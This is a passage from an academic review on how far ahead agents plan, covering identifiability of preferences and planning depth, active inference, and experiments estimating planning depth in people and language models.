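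Leaving out concern that an agent cannot act on does not make predictions of its behaviour any worse, because such concern does not affect what the agent does. But it is a serious omission for anyone who wants to know what matters to the agent. Doctor and colleagues propose that our moral duties towards a being should depend on how much care it can show for others. By that standard, a measure based only on actions would underrate a being that wished others well but could do nothing for them.

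The test is harder to interpret in models where the preferences are about observations. The worried friend can't affect the operation but can decide whether to phone the hospital. If they prefer good news to no news, and no news to bad news, those preferences could affect whether they call. The test would then detect concern about hearing how the operation went, which is different from concern about the patient. Some versions of active inference avoid this confusion by using preferences over hidden states.

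### Care, vulnerability and death

A thermostat-like agent could have a preference for every hour of the next century and still have nothing at stake. In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) argue that care depends on being vulnerable and mortal. They call an agent mortal if it can enter a terminal state, where it can no longer act or recover. An agent is vulnerable to the extent that damage to its senses, its means of acting or its way of choosing actions makes such a state more likely.

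Christov-Moore and colleagues start from the fact that a living thing tends to break down unless it acts to prevent this. To survive for long in an unpredictable world, it has to keep many future options open. Other agents can add to those options or take them away, so protecting a reliable partner can protect the agent itself. They add that an embodied agent has no sharp boundary between itself and its surroundings, so it may come to treat a partner that coordinates closely with it as part of itself.

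The first part of this argument links care for others to time, because a partner who will be useful next year matters only to an agent that plans that far ahead. Similarly, in the prisoner's dilemma simulations, an agent that looked one round further ahead cooperated more with a tit-for-tat partner, though it gave the partner's payoff the same weight. An agent that helps others only because it will need them should stop helping once it will no longer need them, however far ahead it plans.

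Two computational results that Christov-Moore and colleagues cite bear on whether care is more than a preference. In one, simulated agents had to keep their bodily conditions within limits to survive. Being able to observe a partner's needs was not enough to make them help; they helped only when the partner's departures from a healthy condition also counted as their own. In the other, an agent sought to keep many actions and states available to itself. When its representation included the states of a "pet", it gave up some of its own freedom so that the pet could move around more.

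Both results fit the simpler view that care is a preference that guides action. The helpful agents differed from the unhelpful ones in that the quantity they tried to improve included another's condition. In active inference, this difference would be a change to $C$. Doctor and colleagues describe the growth of compassion similarly, as sensors that once monitored an agent's own state coming to monitor others. Vulnerability may explain where such preferences come from and why an agent can't easily give them up, but the simulations don't show that it is a further part of care itself.

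Mortality can also limit how far ahead an agent effectively cares. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of breaking down at every step, whatever it does, and its choices don't affect anything that happens after it breaks down. It has about a 50% chance of lasting 69 steps, so a preference about an outcome that far away has about half the weight it would have for an agent that couldn't break down. The risk works like a discount factor of 0.99 per step, even if the agent cares equally about every moment it might live to see.

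People also care about times they won't live to see. A parent who writes a will is acting on a preference about what happens after their death. A model whose preferences concern only the agent's own observations can't represent this preference, because the parent will observe nothing by then. If the model has preferences over hidden states instead, the parent's horizon of concern can extend past their death, provided their planning does too.

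## What choices can reveal about planning depth

A modeller can look up a simulated agent's planning depth in its code. With an animal or a person, an observer often has only choices to go on, and those depend on preferences as well as depth. The jays that hid food where they would later need it might have been planning ahead, or they might have tended to hide food wherever they hadn't usually found it. A hidden quantity is identifiable from a given kind of data if enough of that data could single out its value. Planning depth usually isn't identifiable from choices alone, so the observer also has to assume something about what the agent wants.

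### Two agents with the same choices

In the earlier choice between a snack at the first step and a meal at the third, an agent with a planning depth of three goes right, towards the meal, with odds of 3.5 to 1, or a probability of 0.78. An agent with a planning depth of one would go right with the same probability if it liked the right-hand corridor for its own sake, perhaps because the corridor is warm, and preferred it 3.5 times as much as the snack. An observer who saw only this choice couldn't tell the two agents apart, however often they repeated it.

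The observer can tell the two agents apart by removing the meal and informing both that it is gone before they choose again. For the planner, the two paths now differ only in the snack at the first step, so it switches to left by 2 to 1. The corridor-lover still goes right by 3.5 to 1, because the corridor is as warm as before.

One choice is weak evidence, since both agents choose partly at random. The planner is three times as likely as the corridor-lover to turn left. Ten choices by planners would typically favour the correct explanation by about 90 to 1.

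The agents must make those choices before they experience the change. If the agent that likes the corridor acquired that taste from past meals, a few unrewarded trips could remove it, and then that agent would go left too. The observer therefore needs ten similar agents or ten separate changes. The satiety experiments with jays had this weakness, because the birds recovered their food between sessions.

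A switch to the left shows that the agent's choice depended on the meal, but it doesn't give an exact depth. An agent with a depth of ten would also switch, and so would one that reasoned backward from the meal as its goal. A failure to switch is ambiguous too, because the agent may not have understood the announcement.

### Separating goals from planning

The corridor-lover is one case of a general problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent by a reward function and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward function into a strategy. A strategy here gives the agent's action in every state. (Reinforcement learning researchers call this a policy, a word that active inference uses for a sequence of actions.)

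Armstrong and Mindermann consider an easy case for the observer, who already knows the agent's whole strategy and how the environment works. The agent's action depends only on its present state and involves no randomness. Even so, for any strategy and any reward function, some planner produces that strategy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can output the same strategy whatever the reward function is.

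The same problem arises with a less contrived planner, the greedy planner, which takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward and so has a planning depth of one. If the reward is 1 for the action the agent actually takes in each state and 0 for every other action, the greedy planner reproduces the agent's strategy exactly. A chess grandmaster's games are therefore consistent with a player who never looks ahead and finds each move she makes rewarding in itself.

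Armstrong and Mindermann find that looking for the simplest explanation does not help rule out the greedy one, in which the grandmaster enjoys thousands of particular moves, even though wanting to win seems much simpler. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any explanation that fits the grandmaster's play has to contain enough information to generate her strategy. Given a program that generates it, a few more lines of code define a reward for doing whatever that program does. The greedy explanation is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest explanation of any kind, assuming a programming language in which those extra lines are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the explanation people would accept as reasonable is longer than the greedy one.

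The shortest program for the grandmaster's strategy might well search many moves ahead. The greedy explanation can also be short, because its reward function can run that same search and reward the move it finds. Program length therefore can't show whether the search belongs in the planner or in the reward function.

Removing the meal tests planning depth only if the observer assumes that news about the third step leaves the agent's liking for the first step unchanged. Otherwise, if the description of a state includes what the agent has heard, a greedy planner with a depth of one could make the same choices because it likes the corridor only when there is a meal at the end. The assumption is plausible for a warm corridor, but the choices don't establish it. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and conclude that observers need them.

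*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) turns this conclusion into a method in which the observer assumes some features of the agent and estimates the rest. A researcher could assume that people playing a game want as many points as possible and estimate how deeply they plan, or assume a planning depth and estimate their preferences. Estimating both at once requires some other restriction.

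### Cut-offs and other ways of discounting

In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) examine what an observer can learn about an agent's rewards after assuming how the agent weighs the future. They treat a cut-off as one kind of discount function, alongside geometric and hyperbolic discounting. Hyperbolic discounting gives an outcome $t$ steps away a weight of $1/(1+kt)$.

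Skalse and Abate's main results assume a finite environment in which every episode ends within a fixed number of steps, and an agent that chooses by softmax. The observer knows the environment, the discount function and the agent's exact choice probabilities. Several reward functions still fit those probabilities, because adding the same amount to the score of every action in a state cancels out in the softmax. Skalse and Abate prove that for any choice of these amounts, one for each state, some reward function produces the new scores.

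They construct these reward functions backward from the end of an episode, and the same construction shows that planning depth is hidden too. An observer can assume any depth and begin with the final states, choosing rewards that reproduce the observed choice probabilities. One step earlier, the observer works out what an agent of that depth would expect from the later rewards, and sets the immediate rewards to make up the difference. Repeating this back to the start gives a reward function that fits all the agent's choices, provided that every action has some chance of being chosen. Every planning depth can therefore explain the same behaviour in a single environment if the observer may choose the rewards freely.

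Assuming the wrong depth matters when an observer uses the inferred preferences to make predictions. In the snack example, an agent with a depth of two goes left by 2 to 1 whether it prefers the meal seven times as much as nothing or no more than nothing. If it began to plan three steps ahead, it would go right by 3.5 to 1 in the first case and left by 2 to 1 in the second. An observer couldn't tell from its earlier choices which would happen.

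Suppose an observer watches an agent with a depth of one and wants to predict a deeper planner, or the reverse. Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of ambiguity then arises in any episodic environment where the agent's actions can change the probability of reaching at least one non-terminal state. For two depths greater than one, such as two and three, they prove only that the ambiguity arises in some environment, provided it has enough states for the two cut-offs to differ.

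They also use an older result that only geometric discounting guarantees that an agent never changes its ranking of two plans just because time has passed. An observer can therefore look for such changes. In a version of their gym example, a workout tomorrow has a value of −16 that day and 30 the day after, while staying at home has a value of 0. The agent can commit today or decide tomorrow.

| How the agent weighs the future | Value of the workout today | Value of the workout tomorrow |
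|---|---|---|
| Cut-off after two days | −16 | 14 |
| Hyperbolic, $k = 1$ | 2 | −1 |
| Geometric, $\gamma = 0.8$ | 6.4 | 8 |

The agent with a cut-off refuses today, because the benefit lies outside the two days it evaluates, but agrees tomorrow. The hyperbolic discounter signs up today and backs out tomorrow. The geometric discounter wants to go on both days, and it would make the same choice on both days for any $\gamma$ above zero. If the observer can assume the agent's tastes stay the same, a change of mind rules out geometric discounting, and in this example the direction of the change distinguishes a moving cut-off from hyperbolic discounting.

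Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) prove in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* that a cut-off is never a rescaled form of geometric discounting. Let $w_k$ be the weight of the reward $k$ steps after the first, with $w_0$ positive and every weight zero from step $h$ onwards. The equation $w_k = c\gamma^k$ cannot hold at every step for any constant $c > 0$ and discount factor $\gamma$ strictly between 0 and 1, because $c\gamma^k$ is always positive.

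That proposition compares weights, but an observer sees only choices. In the snack example, a geometric discounter with $\gamma = 0.9$ goes right with the same odds as the planner, 3.5 to 1, if its log preferences are about 1.42 times as strong. The observer could tell them apart by moving the meal to the fourth step. The planner, whose cut-off is at three, would then go left with odds of 2 to 1, while the discounter would still go right with odds of 2.8 to 1.

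Moving the meal reveals less about the planning depth of an agent that has learned how good its later situations are. In the model Kim and colleagues use, each planner adds up rewards for $h$ steps and uses a learned estimate of the rewards after that. They show that if the estimate were exact, each action's expected advantage would be the same for every value of $h$, so depth affects these planners only because their estimates are imperfect.

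Very patient agents can also be impossible to tell apart. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) uses the fact that any environment with finitely many states and actions has a threshold discount factor above which the same strategies remain optimal. In the snack example, the threshold is about 0.60. An agent that always takes the best option goes right whether its discount factor is 0.61 or 0.99, so its choice reveals only a lower limit on its patience. A softmax agent would reveal more, because its odds of going right keep changing as the discount factor rises.

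### Comparing agents with the same preferences

The choices of several agents can reveal more about planning depth than those of one agent, if the agents have the same preferences. Suppose two such agents, Ada and Ben, face the same choice, and Ada favors left by 2 to 1 while Ben favors right by 3.5 to 1. They must differ in depth, because the same preferences and depth would give the same odds.

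It is harder to tell who plans further ahead. Ben may be planning three steps ahead to reach the meal while Ada plans only one or two. But both may instead like the corridor and dislike the meal. Ben might then look one step ahead and go right for the corridor, while Ada looks three steps ahead and avoids the meal. This second explanation fits the numbers if both weight the corridor 3.5 times as heavily as the snack, and the meal one-seventh as heavily as getting nothing.

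Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, study this problem for experts who discount geometrically and share a reward function but have different, unknown discount factors. Their example is doctors who differ in how aggressively they take patients off ventilators, perhaps because they give different weight to immediate changes in the patient. The experts' strategies must also differ, so that for any two experts there is a state where one expert's action is strictly better, under that expert's own discount factor, than the other's action.

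Earlier work had shown that two experts can be enough to identify the reward up to a constant if the observer knows both discount factors. Yao and colleagues show that if the observer assumes the wrong ones, either no reward function reproduces the experts' behaviour, or exactly one does (up to a constant) and it may be false. The first outcome would alert the observer to the mistake, but the second looks like success. In their experiments with more than two experts, only a small set of discount factors allowed any reward function to fit, so the data often came close to identifying both the reward and the discount factors. This is an experimental finding, not a theorem, and it depends on the experts really having the same goal.

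### The complete class theorem and fitted priors

Active inference researchers often explain a person's behaviour by finding prior beliefs that would make it optimal. They justify this with the complete class theorem, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s.

Suppose someone is deciding whether to take an umbrella. Taking it causes 1 unit of inconvenience whatever the weather. Going without causes 3 units if it rains and none if it stays dry. Holding a newspaper overhead all day causes 2 units, rain or dry. The newspaper is inadmissible, meaning that some other option is never worse and sometimes better. Here the umbrella is always better, so no belief about rain could make the newspaper the best choice. The umbrella is admissible, and it is the best choice for anyone who thinks the chance of rain is above one-third.

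The theorem extends this pattern to rules that choose an action after seeing some evidence. Every admissible rule minimises expected loss under some prior belief. According to *Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021), this holds if the set of possible states of the world is compact (for ordinary numbers, closed and bounded), the expected loss of every rule varies continuously across those states, and the set of achievable losses includes its own lower edge. In more general settings, *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) explains, some admissible rules are only limits of optimal ones. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021) points out that the reverse of the theorem can also fail, since a rule can be optimal under some prior and still be inadmissible. This can happen if the prior gives no probability to the cases where the rule does badly.

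The theorem guarantees that a suitable prior exists, but not that the person holds it. If the cost function assigns 20 to getting wet instead of 3, taking the umbrella is best for anyone who puts the chance of rain above 5%. The same choice could come from someone who expects rain or from someone who hates getting wet. Friston, Adams and Montague (2012), in *What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?*, accept that more than one pair of prior and cost function can make the same rule optimal. They also object that explaining behaviour by a reward function is circular if the function is defined as whatever the behaviour maximises. The same objection applies to a prior fitted to behaviour, unless the prior also predicts something new.

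Some papers apply the theorem without its conditions. *The Active Inference Model of Coherence Therapy* says the theorem suggests that any behaviour, even pathological behaviour, is optimal under some prior. The newspaper shows that this is false if the costs are fixed, although a psychologist who may also choose the costs can rationalise any behaviour. The review *Computational psychiatry* acknowledges that the theorem could seem to license "just so" stories, but defends using it in practice to characterise each patient by the prior beliefs that would make her behaviour optimal.

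Such a profile depends on the planning depth the researcher assumes. For example, a patient might love meals but plan only two steps ahead, so that she goes left by 2 to 1. A researcher who assumed a depth of three would infer that she doesn't prefer a meal to nothing, and so would mistake her short planning depth for a loss of interest in food. The researcher couldn't use the theorem to detect this mistake, because the patient's behaviour is optimal under both combinations of depth and preferences.

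### What success at long tasks reveals

An observer who sets an agent's goals can investigate what the agent has learned about its environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent good enough at multi-step tasks must have learned how its environment works.

They assume a finite environment that the agent observes fully, with at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, where the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, such as reaching a room and then pressing a button, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable chance. Its responses to goals then determine an estimate $\hat{P}$ of each transition probability $P$, with an error of at most

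$$|\hat{P} - P| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The observer gets the estimate by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door with a probability the observer doesn't know. The agent succeeds if the door opens at most 30 times in 100 pulls or if it opens more than 30 times, but its first move commits it to one of these results. A competent agent commits to the likelier one. The observer can estimate how often the door opens by raising the threshold from 30 and noting when the agent switches its choice.

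If $P$ is 0.5 and $\delta$ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 for goals with 11 sub-goals and 0.07 for goals with 101. For an event with a probability of 0.01, the error at 101 sub-goals is at most about 0.015. That limit is larger than the probability itself, so an agent this skilled need not have learned that the event can happen.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about it. The average error still fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

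If a short-sighted agent only has to reach goals with its next step, even perfect performance puts no limits on the value of any transition probability. When such an agent performs perfectly and pulls a lever to open a door, we can infer that no other action was more likely to work, but the lever's chance of working could still be anything from 0 to 1. The agent might have an excellent model of its environment, but we can't infer that from its performance on one-step goals.

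Success at long goals doesn't measure planning depth either. The number $n$ counts sub-goals, and one sub-goal can take any number of steps. Richens and colleagues also stress that their proof shows the agent's strategy contains information about the environment, not that the agent uses it to plan. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that a greedy planner with a suitable reward function for each goal would behave identically, but those reward functions would then have to contain the information. An agent that succeeds at long tasks must store knowledge of consequences somewhere, but it could have acquired that knowledge during training and now act without looking ahead.

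Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't observe everything. Real agents are much better at some tasks than others, so *World Models in Pieces* (2026) groups goals whose best chance of success depends on a single transition probability. Skill at those goals is then evidence about that transition alone. An agent could therefore be shown to have an accurate model of one part of its environment while its model of the rest remains unknown.

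### Is the model in the agent or in the description?

Richens and colleagues contrast their result with theorems that assign beliefs and preferences to any agent whose choices are consistent enough. Such a theorem might assign a world model to an agent that acts at random. A similar worry applies to the generative models of active inference. Realists hold that an organism contains such a model, while instrumentalists see the model as a tool scientists use to describe the organism.

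*Decision-Making in Repeated Games*, a 2025 review, treats the realist view that organisms possess an internal generative model as a premise of active inference. *Canonical neural networks perform active inference* argues for this view by showing that, for a certain class of neural networks, the cost function a network minimises is mathematically equivalent to variational free energy under some generative model. The paper concludes from this that the network's internal states encode beliefs about the outside world. An instrumentalist can accept the mathematics and reply that the equivalence holds in both directions, so anyone who knows the cost function can predict the network's activity without mentioning beliefs.

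Other work by active inference researchers is closer to instrumentalism. Da Costa and colleagues write that a system that settles into a steady state will appear to behave optimally. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022) considers whether such a description also fits what happens inside the system, and calls this "a question that cannot be answered", because the theory defines internal states as inaccessible from outside. But the paper also notes that neuroscientists study those states with brain imaging and invasive procedures, so laboratory work may be able to answer the question even if observing behaviour can't.

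Critics doubt that the description is useful even as a tool. One could describe a thermostat as predicting a constant temperature and making the prediction come true. In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, Byrnes finds it easier to think of the thermostat as a feedback controller, for example when working out what would happen if its spring became sticky. *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* answers that the principle is a mathematical tool for doing physics at the level of beliefs. This is a reasonable defence of the tool, but it gives no reason to think that the thermostat has a model.

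An instrumentalist and a realist could both test the planner and the corridor-lover by removing the meal. The instrumentalist would want to know which description better predicts new choices, and the realist would want to know which computation the agent performs. If two descriptions predicted every choice equally well, the instrumentalist would have no further question about depth, but the realist would look inside the agent, perhaps for brain activity that represents the meal before the animal turns. For simulated agents, the realist is clearly right that there is something to find, because the planner's code evaluates three steps and the corridor-lover's evaluates one.

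Friston's distinction between a virus and a vegan also requires planning depth to be a real property of the system. If depth belonged only to the description, a biologist could describe a virus as planning ten steps ahead and choose preferences that fit its behaviour. The virus would then qualify as an agent because of how the biologist described it.

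## Experiments that estimate planning depth in people and machines

To measure planning depth without knowing people's preferences, psychologists usually give people a game with points and assume that the players want the points. They then find the planning depth that best explains the players' moves.

### Estimating depth from a spaceship game

In the Space Adventure Task, a player flies a spaceship among six planets and tries to collect fuel. Arriving at a planet adds or removes fuel, depending on its type. At each step, the player can move to the next planet clockwise, which uses 2 units of fuel, or jump to a particular planet further away, which uses 5. A jump reaches its target with a probability of 90% in some rounds and 50% in others. If it misses, the ship lands on one of the target's two neighbours. Each round allows either two or three actions.

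Steffen, Marković and colleagues (2023), in *Shorter planning depth and higher response noise during sequential decision-making*, gave 100 rounds of this game to 25 adults under 40 and 27 adults over 60. To estimate how far ahead they planned, the researchers built three simulated planners that know the rules and differ only in depth. A planner of depth $d$ at planet $s$ gives action $a$ the score

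$$Q_d(s,a) = \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\Big[r(s') - c(a) + \max_{a'} Q_{d-1}(s',a')\Big], \qquad Q_0 = 0$$

The sum runs over the planets $s'$ where the ship might land, $r(s')$ is the fuel gained or lost there, and $c(a)$ is the cost of the action. The depth-1 planner counts only the next planet, while the depth-3 planner also counts the best it could do with two more actions.

Each planner then jumps with probability

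$$P(\text{jump}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[Q_d(s,\text{jump}) - Q_d(s,\text{move})] + \theta\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the two-option version of the softmax. A larger $\beta$ makes choices follow the scores more closely, and $\theta$ is a general bias towards jumping.

Suppose that in one round, the three planners would jump with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, and that all three depths are equally likely to begin with. Bayes' rule then gives these probabilities for the player's depth:

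| Depth | Chance of jumping | Probability of this depth if the player jumps | Probability of this depth if the player moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.06 |

The average depth is 2.7 if the player jumps and 1.6 if the player moves. Steffen and colleagues averaged such estimates over many rounds. They also estimated each person's $\beta$ and $\theta$ and how quickly each person learned how reliable jumps were. They used only the first choice in each round because they assumed that people do most of their planning before they act.

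A mean depth of 2 can describe a player who always plans two steps ahead, or one who plans one step ahead in half the rounds and three in the other half.

Researchers check such a method with parameter recovery, in which they simulate players with known planning depths, apply the method to the simulated choices, and see whether it recovers those depths. Steffen and colleagues found that the true values of their parameters fell within the 95% credible intervals, and that the true depth was the most probable one in at least 95% of samples from the fitted distribution. The method can therefore tell the three planners apart. But recovery tests only cover players who plan like one of the simulated planners, and a real person may not. Steffen and colleagues note that someone who plans far ahead but misremembers where jumps lead could make much the same choices as a shallow planner who remembers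 correctly.

Younger adults planned an average of 2.1 steps ahead, and older adults planned 1.8. Older adults also chose more randomly, with an average $\beta$ of 1.1 compared with 1.8 for younger adults. The difference in depth remained after Steffen and colleagues controlled for working memory, processing speed and response time.

The difference between the groups is more informative than the two averages. The method starts with equal probabilities for all the depths a round allows, so a player who pressed keys at random would get an estimate of about 1.5 in two-action rounds and 2 in three-action rounds, or 1.75 overall, which is close to the older adults' 1.8. The older adults weren't choosing at random, since their choices followed the planners' scores to some extent, but the average alone would not show that.

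Estimated depth was about 0.7 steps greater in rounds of three actions than in rounds of two. Steffen and colleagues interpret this as people making more effort when the task requires it. But raising the maximum permitted depth from two to three would raise even a random player's estimate by 0.5, so most of the increase could come from the estimation method.

### Ignoring unlikely branches

A planner who considers every place a jump might land examines four outcomes at each step, one for moving and three for jumping. Over three steps, that makes $4^3 = 64$ branches. In *Heuristic pruning of decision trees at low probabilities and probability discounting in sequential planning*, Sass, Gönner and colleagues (2025) asked whether people simplify the problem by assuming every jump will reach its target. This leaves two outcomes per step and $2^3 = 8$ branches.

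Sass and colleagues ran a revised version of the game, now with three actions in every round, online with 57 younger and 50 older adults. They compared four models. Two evaluated all the branches, and two ignored the unlikely ones. In each pair, one model also discounted the value of uncertain jumps.

After Sass and colleagues adjusted for the number of parameters, both models that ignored unlikely branches explained the choices better than both models that considered every branch. Ignoring unlikely branches also simplified the model, because a player who treats jumps as certain has no success rate to learn. The version without discounting needed three free parameters instead of four.

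In simulations, a player who planned three steps ahead in this way did as well as a full planner when jumps were 90% reliable, and reached 89% of the best performance when they were 50% reliable. This player examines 8 branches, while one who considers every branch but looks only two steps ahead examines 16. A deeper plan can therefore take less work than a shallower one, so planning depth is a poor measure of mental effort unless the planners being compared search equally broadly.

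The simulated rat in the earlier eight-by-eight grid similarly saved effort by dropping branches with a probability below 1/16. Judging by these fits, people prune far more heavily. In the less reliable rounds, they ignored outcomes with a probability of 1/4.

Sass and colleagues used the model with both pruning and discounting to estimate a mean depth of about 2.2 steps for younger adults and 1.5 for older adults. The age difference remained with this model. Random choices would produce an estimate of 2, so the older adults' lower estimate is evidence of shallow planning and not just of noisy choices.

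Older adults also discounted uncertain jumps far more steeply. With their average discounting, a 100-point gain that depends on a 90% reliable jump is worth 36 points, compared with about 75 for younger adults. People who discounted more steeply tended to have shallower estimated planning depths. Sass and colleagues suggest that these people plan less because they expect to have to replan if a jump fails. The two quantities may also be hard to separate, since someone who gives little weight to what follows a jump can make the same choice as someone who doesn't look beyond it.

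The researchers did not estimate how much people discount later rewards, because they could not estimate both discounting and planning depth from the data. They gave every step within the planning depth full weight. A player who considered all three steps but cared less about the third could therefore appear to plan only two steps ahead.

### Depth that changes with the problem

A single average planning depth would be misleading if people planned further ahead whenever a problem required it. Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025) tested whether people do this in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, with 65 people and 90 puzzles on a phone. Each puzzle showed a grid with several gems. The player had 60 seconds to draw a path that collected all the gems without crossing the same point twice, and could back up and try again within that time.

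Always heading for the nearest gem works in some puzzles but leads to a dead end in others, where the player has to consider several gems together. Eluchans and colleagues wrote eight versions of a planner that finds the shortest path through the next $n$ gems, with $n$ from 1 to 8. They defined the depth a puzzle required as the smallest $n$ with which the planner could solve it. They then compared the number of gems the planners collected with the number people collected before first backing up.

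The puzzles were grouped by the minimum planning depth they required, from 1 to 8. In every group, the planner with that minimum depth was most often the best match to people. A planner that adjusted its depth to each puzzle's minimum also matched people better than any planner with a fixed depth.

People could produce this pattern without knowing a puzzle's depth in advance. As Eluchans and colleagues note, they could start with a short plan and extend it until they find one that works. The depth would then measure where their search stopped, which depends on the puzzle, rather than how far they were able to search.

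The evidence against the idea that people always plan shallowly is stronger than the evidence against the idea that they always plan deeply. Eluchans and colleagues improved the fit by letting the planners make occasional random moves. With this change, the adjustable planner did no better than one that always considered eight gems. People might therefore look for a complete route every time and make more mistakes on harder puzzles.

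People also preferred points with many well-connected neighbours, even when these were not on the shortest path. This preference keeps more routes open, so it could help a player avoid some dead ends without foreseeing them. Eluchans and colleagues connect it to empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent has over its future observations.

Kim and colleagues, whose proof about cut-offs and discounting appears in the previous section, let planning depth vary from moment to moment. They analysed two simulated road tasks, in which 52 people crossed a street on foot and 47 people drove along a highway, overtaking other cars. They inferred what people wanted as a single reward function for all depths, then estimated which mixture of depths best explained the actions in each situation.

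On episodes not used in training, a standard model with unlimited planning correctly predicted the person's action 54.9% of the time when crossing the street and 62.9% on the highway. The new model was correct 64.7% and 71.8% of the time.

Only part of that gain came from letting depth vary within an episode. A version with the same planners, but with the mixture of depths fixed for each episode, scored 61.7% and 67.5%. A model that copied people's actions, with no reward function or planning, did better than any of them, at 68.9% and 79.4%. Accurate prediction is therefore weak evidence that people plan the way the planning model describes.

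Near a vehicle, the estimated weights shifted toward shallower planners in the task where people were on foot and toward deeper planners in the task where they were driving.

Kim and colleagues also compared the depths with questionnaire scores. More anxious pedestrians varied their depth less (a correlation of −0.30, p = 0.033), but the link was weaker and not significant after controlling for task score (−0.23, p = 0.11). On the highway, more impulsive drivers shifted their depth more near other cars, with a correlation of 0.42 (p = 0.003) after the same control. The corresponding link for pedestrians was not significant. The highway result needs replication, because the drivers' estimated shifts agreed only weakly with those from a second training run that used a different random start.

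### Opponents and partners

Board games provide evidence that planning depth grows with skill. In four-in-a-row, two players take turns placing pieces on a four-by-nine board, and the first to line up four wins. Van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) fitted people's moves with a model that searches a tree of possible continuations and scores the positions it reaches by patterns such as three pieces in a row. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that these fits put people's depth at between four and six plies (single moves by either player), rising with expertise.

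Estimates for chess vary more. Eluchans and colleagues cite classical studies in which top players looked between 3.6 and 5.4 moves ahead on average, and another study that puts the average for grandmasters at 13.8.

When two people interact, one person's behaviour can hide how far ahead the other plans. Hula, Montague and Dayan (2015) studied a ten-round trust game in *Monte Carlo Planning method estimates planning horizons during interactive social exchange*. In each round, an investor receives 20 units and can send some to a trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee decides how much to return. A trustee who plans ahead may return a generous share early on to encourage larger investments, then keep more later.

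Hula and colleagues allowed planning horizons of 0, 2 or 7 rounds beyond the present one. Each value stands for a range, since players with a horizon of 7 behave almost exactly like players with a horizon of 9. They also used the model to estimate how guilty each player felt about getting more than the other, and how many levels deep each player reasoned about the other's thoughts.

In their recovery test, when a simulated investor with a horizon of 7 played a trustee with a horizon of 2, the method often wrongly estimated the investor's horizon as 2. A short-sighted trustee exploits the investor before trust can build up, so a far-sighted investor has no advantage and makes similar choices to a short-sighted one.

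In data from 195 real pairs, investors had shorter estimated horizons when they played with trustees who had borderline personality disorder, or with trustees of lower socio-economic status, than with anonymous healthy trustees. Hula and colleagues suggest that the investors may have planned less because planning was no use with an erratic partner. Alternatively, they may have planned just as far ahead without it showing in their choices.

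### What the human estimates count

These studies all report depth, but they count different things and allow different answers.

| Study | One step is | Depths allowed | Estimate | Type of model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steffen and colleagues | A flight to a planet | 1 to 3 | 2.1 (younger), 1.8 (older) | Reinforcement learning |
| Sass and colleagues | A flight to a planet | 1 to 3 | 2.2 (younger), 1.5 (older) | Reinforcement learning with pruning |
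| Eluchans and colleagues | A gem | 1 to 8 | The minimum the puzzle requires | Shortest-path planner |
| Kim and colleagues | A moment of walking or driving | 2 to 10 (walking), 12 to 24 (driving) | Varies with the situation | Inverse reinforcement learning |
| Hula and colleagues | A round of exchange | 1, 3 or 8, counting the present round | Depends on the partner | Expected utility |

The highway drivers have the largest depths in the table, but each step lasts 0.2 seconds, so 24 steps cover only 4.8 seconds. In the spaceship game, people took about five to seven seconds to choose, so at that pace a three-step plan would cover about 20 seconds. The highest possible score in that game was three, even for someone saving for a retirement decades away. These depths can show that one group planned further ahead than another in the same game, but they don't measure how far ahead anyone plans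 in daily life.

None of the models in the table is an active inference model, although Marković and Kiebel, who built the two-level exploring agent described earlier, also co-wrote the first spaceship study. Fitting an active inference model to the same choices might give different estimates of planning depth. Before a jump, the player doesn't know where the ship will land, and an active inference agent would value finding out. The formula for epistemic value adds 0.39 to the value of a jump that is 90% reliable, 1.04 to one that is 50% reliable, and nothing to a certain move. Such an agent would therefore lean towards unreliable jumps, unless its preferences for fuel were strong enough to hide the effect. The people in the study by Sass and colleagues leaned slightly towards the certain move instead, and a researcher who fitted an active inference model to their choices would have to explain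 this difference.

### Look-ahead in written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives researchers a written record of the futures considered that they lack with people. To study these records, Chen and colleagues ran a four-in-a-row tournament among 27 language models. They analysed the 14 whose full reasoning they could read, which excluded models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, whose developers release only summaries. They used another language model to turn each of 9,696 records into a tree of the moves and replies it mentioned.

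The language models' trees averaged between 1.0 and 3.5 plies deep, depending on the model, compared with four to six for people. The comparison is rough because Chen and colleagues read the language models' trees directly, while the human figures come from a model fitted to people's moves. Language models that considered more first moves won more often. After the researchers controlled for this, those that looked deeper did not win significantly more often.

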